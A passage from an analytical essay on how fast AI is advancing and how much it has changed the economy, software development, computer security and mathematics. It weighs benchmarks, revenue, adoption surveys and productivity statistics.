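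Differences in whose time is measured could explain much of the rest of the gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If the companies' figures refer to how long their own experienced staff would need, a 33-fold gap shrinks to roughly 2-fold to 7-fold.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to explain away. A fixed share of impossible tasks or a fixed difference in timing would divide the internal horizon by a constant without slowing its growth. Yet from June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. Staff may have started to delegate harder work of the same length, in which case the internal figures understate progress. Or gains on tests may carry over to real work less than they used to, in which case benchmarks exaggerate the current pace of progress as well as the level. Four months of data from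 one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What customers pay

Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model for a test, but customers who keep paying presumably find the model useful in their own work. Todd's figures from spring 2026 cover the leading AI companies but leave out Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

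| Period | Revenue growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2 times | 7.2 months |
| 2025 | 4.7 times | 5.4 months |
| 2026, to spring | 8 times | 4 months |

The doubling time shrinks, so total revenue was accelerating even on a logarithmic scale. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and total growth can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up a rising share of the total. In the invented example below, company A always grows 3.5-fold a year and company B tenfold.

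| Year | A | B | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2 times |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1 times |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6 times |

The total's growth rate keeps rising towards B's. But if many of B's customers are leaving A, this can't last, because B has to slow down once it has most of the market. Customers who switch from Gemini to Claude also distort the figures, because they raise Todd's total without anyone spending more on AI.

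Anthropic tripled its revenue in the first three months of 2026, a pace of 81 times a year, which Todd thought it could not sustain because there was too little compute to serve that many customers. Growth stayed fast all the same. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, and Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of around $65 billion by September. (Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

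Todd's own forecast for the frontier companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, but in October Todd suspected that this was too high. If the forecast covers the same two companies, reaching it from $100 billion in July would require growth of five to seven times a year. That is already below the spring's eightfold pace, so falling short would mean that growth had slowed. A slowdown would be expected if part of the spring's growth came from Anthropic gaining market share.

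Faster revenue growth is only weak evidence that capability is accelerating, because Epoch AI's index rose at a steady rate from late 2024 to September 2026, while revenue growth went from about threefold to eightfold. Revenue growth may have sped up partly because models became good enough for customers to hand over whole tasks, and partly because businesses learned to use models that already existed.

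### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

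| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
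| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

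These misses overlap as evidence, since whatever made models better at maths probably made them better at programming too. They also don't show that progress accelerated after people made the forecasts. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the ECI, the old trend was 6 points a year and the new one was 14, so the midpoint is 10. After 18 months, that forecast would be 6 points too low if models had kept improving by 14 points a year. Forecasters who repeated the mistake would guess too low every year, even if the pace of progress stayed constant.

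Todd also did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects it to gain two points a year will predict 8% two years later, but it will reach 16% if it keeps doubling.

Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that later forecasts were more accurate, which is mild evidence against another large acceleration in 2026. Most of the forecasters who badly underestimated maths and revenue, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

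## When a sector counts as transformed

AI can improve quickly for years without much effect on GDP or employment, because a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes an industry. Forecasts about sectors often run four different things together:

- exposure, the share of a sector's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up
- tested ability, or how well models do on samples of those tasks
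- adoption, meaning how many people and companies use AI, and for how much of their work
- transformation, a large change in how the sector's work is done, visible in its output, prices, jobs or organisation

AI can speed up many of an occupation's tasks and still have little effect on its output or prices. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) scored American occupations on their exposure to language models, and barbers came out reasonably high. The researchers call this result curious and attribute it to counting tasks without regard to their importance. Suppose a barber's job description lists ten tasks, and AI could halve the time needed for four of them, such as booking appointments and keeping accounts. The barber's exposure is 40%. But if those four tasks take up 5% of the working day, AI saves only 2.5% of it, enough for about one extra haircut for every 40. Even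 if AI passed every bookkeeping test and every barber used it daily, the price of a haircut would hardly change.

### How exposure is scored

Eloundou and colleagues started from O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 separately applied three labels:

- E0: a language model would save little or no time, or would make the work worse
- E1: a language model alone could at least halve the time without loss of quality
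- E2: a model alone couldn't do that, but software built on top of one could

The strictest score for an occupation, α, counts only E1 tasks. The next score, β, adds E2 tasks at half weight, and the most generous, ζ, adds them at full weight. An occupation with two E1 tasks, four E2 tasks and four E0 tasks has an α of 20%, a β of 40% and a ζ of 60%.

The average occupation scored 14%, 30% and 46% on the three measures, according to the human ratings. Survey researchers, writers and translators had the highest β scores, all between 82% and 85%. Industries that mostly process information ranked high, while manufacturing, agriculture and mining ranked low. Exposure also rose with education, from a β of 6% for jobs that need almost no preparation to 47% for jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree.

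The labels are less reliable than the decimal places imply. On the strictest measure, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81% of the time, but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so two raters who picked that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 on this measure and roughly 0.6 on the two measures that include software. The human raters also knew a lot about language models but came from few occupations, so they were often judging jobs they had never done.

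The ratings also describe the models of early 2023. They associate science and critical thinking with low exposure, which looks dated now that AI solves open problems in mathematics. Much of the hypothetical software behind the E2 label now exists, so ζ is probably a better guide than α to what AI can do today. Economists have still kept building on the ratings. For example, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same classification and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

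### Testing models on professional tasks

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, measures ability directly. Its 1,320 tasks are drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. One task, for a touring band's sound technician, is to turn a description of five musicians' equipment into a one-page stage plan with every microphone and monitor labelled. An expert then compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and records a win, a tie or a loss for the model.

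*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA* reports 84.9% for its successor, GPT-5.5. Such figures should be labeled as wins alone or wins plus ties, because the public leaderboard reports both. A model that wins 40% of comparisons and ties 30% can appear as 40% or 70%.

More recent results compare models only with each other, so they can't show how often a model would beat a person. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models a web browser and a command line, runs them on the GDPval tasks, and turns blind comparisons into chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These gaps are well within the margins of error. Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over the reference model, DeepSeek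 V4.1 Flash, corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons.

Epoch AI explains that GDPval covers nine sectors, chosen for their size, and within each sector the best-paid occupations that are mostly digital. A good result for manufacturing therefore applies to its desk jobs. Like most benchmarks, GDPval also uses well-specified tasks, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that AI can do 85% of the work in these professions.

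Producing a better document than a professional's is also easier than producing one without mistakes. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion on an expert's list. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September, at 33.2%.

### Who uses AI, and for what

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people do with Claude by matching samples of their conversations to work tasks. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found more than 3,000 tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of the sample, and most of the frequent tasks involved coding. The September 2025 report also covered businesses whose own software calls Claude. Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automation, where the model does the task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of use in the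 Claude app.

Use has not shifted steadily from collaboration towards automation. By February 2026, 53% of conversations in the app were collaborative, up from 52% in November. Automation had fallen sharply in the business data, though PPC Land attributes this partly to a change in how workflows are classified. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of how users think AI is changing their work.

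The Anthropic Economic Index measures each task's share of Claude use, not the share of workers who use Claude. Translators had one of the highest exposure scores, but their category accounted for only 0.71% of use in January, mostly reviewing and checking, according to Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026*. The small share could mean that few translators use Claude or that there are few translators.

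Surveys measure adoption more directly, but their estimates range from 18% to 69%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% of businesses used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Part of the gap comes from company size. If 10 firms with 500 employees each use AI and 90 firms with five employees each don't, only 10% of firms use AI, but they employ 92% of the workers.

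All these figures count light use. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, call adoption in US firms "widespread but shallow". Executives in a Federal Reserve-backed survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026). By the count Todd used to score forecasts, people did only 5.7% of work tasks with AI help at the end of 2025.

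### Where the rankings disagree

| Measure | What comes out on top | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (Eloundou and colleagues) | Information industries, writing, translation, survey research | Raters judged 2023 models and unfamiliar jobs |
| Tested ability (GDPval) | No overall ranking, since OpenAI chose sectors by size | Covers mostly digital, well-paid jobs |
| Use of Claude (Anthropic) | Coding, then office work for businesses, and education and writing in the app | One company's customers |
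| Executives' expected gains (Baslandze and colleagues) | High-skill services and finance | Opinions |

The measures broadly indicate that AI will affect computer work before physical work. Manufacturing only appears to be an exception, because GDPval covers its desk jobs while the exposure scores cover its whole workforce.

The lists disagree mainly about the order of desk jobs. Raters put translators and writers at the top, whereas use is heaviest in programming. Programmers may have found AI easier to adopt because they can run code to see whether it works and their tools already accept text from a model. If so, use in the other exposed occupations should catch up as AI output becomes easier to check. But the 2023 raters may also have overrated occupations whose written tasks look simple on paper. Finance ranks high on more than one list. Executives expect large gains there, and human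 raters gave tax preparers and financial quantitative analysts a ζ of 100%.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* turns exposure into a forecast for the whole economy:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem. For example, if electricity makes up 2% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by about 0.2%.

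*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, reports that Acemoglu's estimate assumes about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, a figure based on Eloundou and colleagues, and that AI would pay for itself within the decade on 23% of those. Together, these assumptions imply that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy. Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years, which implies an average cost saving of about 14.4% on the affected tasks. GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

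Later progress has changed the first two inputs a lot. Eloundou and colleagues put the exposed share of tasks at 47–56% when software built on language models is included, and much of that software now exists. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability has been falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. There is less evidence about the cost saving, partly because METR can no longer find enough programmers willing to work without AI for a reliable comparison.

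The table shows the effect of changing each input alone and then all three together. The 50% exposure is based on Eloundou and colleagues, but the 80% profitable share and the doubled saving are only illustrations.

| Case | Exposed | Profitable | Saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| More exposure | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| Cheaper AI | 20% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
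| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| All three | 50% | 80% | 28.8% | 11.5% |

No single change makes the result large, but the inputs multiply, so together the changes raise it 17-fold. The bottom row amounts to about 1.1% a year, which would be a big change for an economy whose output per hour has recently grown 2.3% a year.

One of Acemoglu's inputs already looks too low. He assumed AI would be used for 4.6% of work tasks within a decade, but people were using it for 5.7% by the end of 2025. This doesn't show that AI saves the 14% per task he also assumed, since plenty of AI help is a quick question that saves a minute.

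*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could raise output. The formula covers only existing tasks that become cheaper, so it omits new drugs and research that speeds up progress elsewhere. It can also understate the gain when savings are large. If AI did half of all work at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 50%. But if the displaced workers could all move to the other half, and the economy needed both halves in fixed proportions, output would double. The 0.66% is therefore best read as a forecast for AI that remains a moderately useful tool, and Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound on that assumption.

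### Does adoption take decades?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even much better AI will spread slowly. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Training a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to rely on that tool is diffusion. They consider most generative AI advances so far to be inventions and think diffusion is still a long way off.

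In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) describes factories that used belts to carry power from one large engine to every machine. Replacing that engine with an electric motor changed little. The big gains required owners to redesign their factories. Companies that give staff a chatbot but keep the same approvals, meetings and job descriptions may be at a similar stage.

The opposing argument is that AI able to replace whole workers wouldn't need a redesigned factory. It could use the same email, software and instructions as the person it replaced, and a company could run a thousand copies as soon as the first one worked. If a redesign were needed, the AI might do it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* adds that earlier machines replaced muscle and left the mental work to people, so the Industrial Revolution may be a poor guide to machines that take over the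 mental work as well.

Some evidence suggests that AI is spreading quickly. Allen reports that the share of US firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the survey's method changed. The share was 18% in late 2025, and would reach 85% by late 2028 if it kept growing at that rate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has also grown several-fold a year. But these figures mostly reflect people buying a tool. None of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees, so nobody has yet observed how quickly companies would adopt a system that met that standard.

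The two sides are therefore arguing partly about different technologies, but they do disagree about what slows adoption. If the main obstacle is the effort of fitting work around a limited tool, better AI removes it. But even a perfect digital worker would face much the same delays if the main obstacles are regulation, liability and customers who want to deal with a responsible person. The balance surely varies by sector, and a software start-up faces far fewer of these obstacles than a hospital.

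### What the economy-wide figures show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*), then revised this to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, so there is no obvious acceleration.

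A modest effect of AI would be hard to detect, though. Executives in the Federal Reserve-backed survey expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over three years, or a little under half a point a year, and the revision alone moved the annual figure by 0.3 points.

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that the US has entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On this view, companies first spend money and time learning to use a technology, which holds down measured productivity, and see the gains later. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas) also found signs of AI gains in the aggregate data by March 2026, after a large upward revision.

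*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far and attributes most of the recent pickup to factors that predate generative AI. It also finds small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an impact on early-career workers. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity grew faster in industries where more firms had adopted AI. However, a small set of industries accounted for most of the national gain, and adoption explained little of it. For now, the industry data favor the cautious reading that AI has contributed little to the productivity pickup.

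Labor's share of income fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau's series began in 1947, and people sometimes take this decline as a sign of automation. By a broader measure, workers' combined income fell below half of GDP for the first time since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). Labor's share falls whenever real pay grows more slowly than output per hour, and real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the past year. AI might be contributing, but the decline was well under way before chatbots came into use. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

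The clearest effect on GDP so far comes from building data centers. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter, investment in data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output, so GDP was only about 0.3% higher. The gain was about 0.6% including the extra spending encouraged by the stock market boom.

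These estimates cover spending, so the 0.3% would be the same if the new data centers stood idle. Furman sees signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell 22%. If the building boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth in the following year would be about half a percentage point lower in the model. That estimate may be too low, since Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses to any change.

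## Software, computer security and scientific research

Software, computer security and scientific research employ a small share of the workforce, so AI could transform all three with little effect on national productivity. Many forecasters expected these fields to change first, because a computer can often check the work by running it, testing it or verifying a proof.

### Why checking matters

Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, a blog post from July 2025, starts from the fact that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. As 极客慢生活 summarises Wei's "law", the easier it is to check a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easy to check if it meets five conditions:

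- answers are objectively right or wrong
- one check takes seconds
- a computer can check many answers at once
- the result closely matches the answer's real quality
- the score can rank answers, not just pass or fail them

Automatic checks supply rewards for reinforcement learning, and after training they let a model keep trying without supervision. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts and the check is perfect, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one confirmed solution 99.5% of the time, without anyone having to read the failed attempts.

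An unreliable check is much less useful on hard problems. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 92% of the answers it accepts are right when the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, but only 9% are right when the model succeeds on one attempt in a thousand.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. Programmers had been writing tests for decades, so software was unusually ready for AI.

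### How much code AI writes

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted that AI would write 95% of code by about 2030.

Amodei's forecast was too early. Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the new production code at Anthropic itself. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved the code.

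Surveys of other developers give lower figures. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the AI-generated share at 47%. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but Scott's forecast now looks cautious for the leading AI companies.

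People can write more code than before even when AI writes most of it. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they used to. If AI writes 80% of that, people still write 1.6 times as much as before. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, told an interviewer that coding was no longer the bottleneck.

### Developers' jobs and pay

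The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young software developers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used US payroll records and found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment changed but pay hardly did.

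AI may not have caused all of that decline. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The decline also began before AI agents could do much programming on their own, so it is hard to attribute the early part to them.

More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that developers and small software companies see their opportunities shrinking. It also reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's design software and Microsoft's office software appeared within days of each other in October. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that engineers think selling software by subscription is a dying business.

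Cheaper software could also create work. If AI halves the labor needed for each project, employers would have to commission twice as many projects to need as many developers as before. There is no good measure yet of how much additional useful software the industry produces, and lines of code are a poor substitute.

### Rebuilding games from finished programs

A compiler turns a game's source code into instructions for a processor, and most of the names and comments are lost. Hobbyists reverse this process to preserve old games, modify them or run them on new machines. In matching decompilation, they write new source code that compiles into exactly the same bytes as the original.

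Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take a team of volunteers years, but the task suits AI extremely well. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the finished program serves as the answer to check against. An agent can rewrite one function, compile it, compare the bytes to see how close it came, and try again. This process meets all of Wei's conditions.

Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes a three-month project in which AI agents rebuilt a popular shooter. Heumann doesn't name the game, but the Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 83% of the rebuilt functions match the original byte for byte. The agents processed more than 5 billion tokens a day on average, far more than people could read, so the project depended on automatic checks.

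On October 15 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, wrote that AI could speed up decompilation a lot "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", but that it had broken the community because people were using it to finish other people's projects and rush out barely functional versions. Encounter said the site's progress counter, which had once motivated volunteers, had become a "hollow numbers game". The byte comparison measures whether code matches, but doesn't measure how readable the code is or how well a version for a new machine works.

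This is a small sector, but AI has transformed it by any reasonable definition. The output, the labor required and the way the work is organised all changed within months.

### Finding security flaws faster than people can fix them

Security researchers record publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. At the year's average pace, 2026 would end with about 112,000.

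That is high but within the range specialists had considered possible. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that an international forum of security teams forecast more than 50,000 CVEs, with a 90% interval reaching almost 118,000.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to people searching for flaws with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing backlogs and open-source projects publishing more advisories. Microsoft's figures are harder to explain without AI. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft averaged about 100 advisories a month before June and published 1,415 in October.

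Attackers use very few of these flaws. By VulnCheck's count, they have exploited 1,363 so far this year, or about 1.4% of the total. That share has held steady while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled. The US government's catalogue of flaws with confirmed attacks shows a smaller increase. Additions to it rose 37% while recorded flaws rose 105%, so the exploited share fell by about a third on that measure.

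However, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, shows how far fixing flaws has fallen behind finding them. As of November 2, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, of which 6,009 had been confirmed valid (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026).

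| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

(The last two rows come from a separate ledger, so the stages don't fit together exactly.)

VulnCheck, a critic of the project, points out in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. The figure of 217 fixes is probably too low. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches by the end of November. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even so, 629 is only about an eighth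 of the disclosed flaws.

The bottleneck is that people must confirm reports of flaws, write safe fixes and get users to install them. A model can often prove that a flaw exists by making the program crash, but it is harder to show that a fix won't break something users depend on. Confirming reports also takes time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner, whose findings are not reviewed by people first.

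Suppose a project can fix 10 flaws a week and reports rise from 8 a week to 20. The project fixes only two more flaws a week than before, and its backlog grows by 10 every week.

Maintainers and companies have started to change their procedures. Since late October, curl has handled less serious flaws in public, where more people can help. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. It argues that AI can help write fixes, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers would soon find the flaw anyway, but volunteer maintainers would have to fix flaws sooner without having more hours to work on them.

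Cisco's security researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Much of the surge would then be a one-time gain for defenders, provided they fix the flaws AI finds. But AI also produces a lot of new code, which will have its own flaws.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians can now check proofs almost without error in the programming language Lean. Every step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program verifies all of them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

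On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version, and runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. It passed several independent checks within a day. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming one of these hypotheses now hold without that assumption.

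Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each has 2.4 billion billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut taught to undergraduates finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

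OpenAI followed on November 24 with a proof about multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the AI proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. For n = 10,000, reducing the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps about threefold, ignoring constant factors. Nobody used earlier record-setting methods in practice because their constant factors were so large.

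Yates thinks people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. The proof also changes the order in which mathematicians work. Experts usually come to understand an important proof during the months they spend checking it, but here they knew within a day that the result was true without knowing why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

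De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from, so the Lean code doesn't qualify. They report that many mathematicians are unhappy about the year's results, and that some worry the field may no longer need them. Their definition has a drawback, because they also acknowledge that proofs by people are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The Lean proof gives better grounds for believing the theorem than most published proofs do. But they point to work that remains, since results still have to be explained and someone has to decide which questions deserve an answer, and no program can score that work yet.

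### Why experiments take longer

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast that systems able to produce new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. Forecasts for the experimental sciences are just as ambitious but less precise about dates. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

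A proposed material or chemical reaction fails most of Wei's conditions. Suggesting one is easy, but to test it a laboratory has to buy the ingredients, make the sample and measure it. Each attempt takes equipment and time, so a laboratory can't run thousands overnight as a programmer can.

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job, applies here too. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks of planning and analysis and 80 weeks of experiments. AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to reduce the experiments to 10 weeks. It could do so by choosing better candidates to test, for instance if 8 in 100 worked instead of 1 in 100. Robots and simulations could also help. The forecast of a tenfold speed-up therefore depends much more on how well AI can predict experimental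 results than on how fast it can read papers or write code.

Checks can still be unreliable when robots run the experiments. In 2023 researchers at A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and their colleagues re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that none of the compounds was new, because there were errors in the automated analysis of the X-ray measurements used to identify them. A faster laboratory with the same fault would have produced more false discoveries.

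Progress should come sooner in sciences that already have many reliable answers for AI to learn from. Weather forecasting is one, since forecasters can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into daily operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one.

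## Office work, media and education

Most office work can't be checked automatically. Somebody has to read a contract to know whether it protects the client, so by Wei's reasoning AI should take over this kind of work later than programming. But far more people do office work than programming, and the most alarming job forecasts are mainly about office work.

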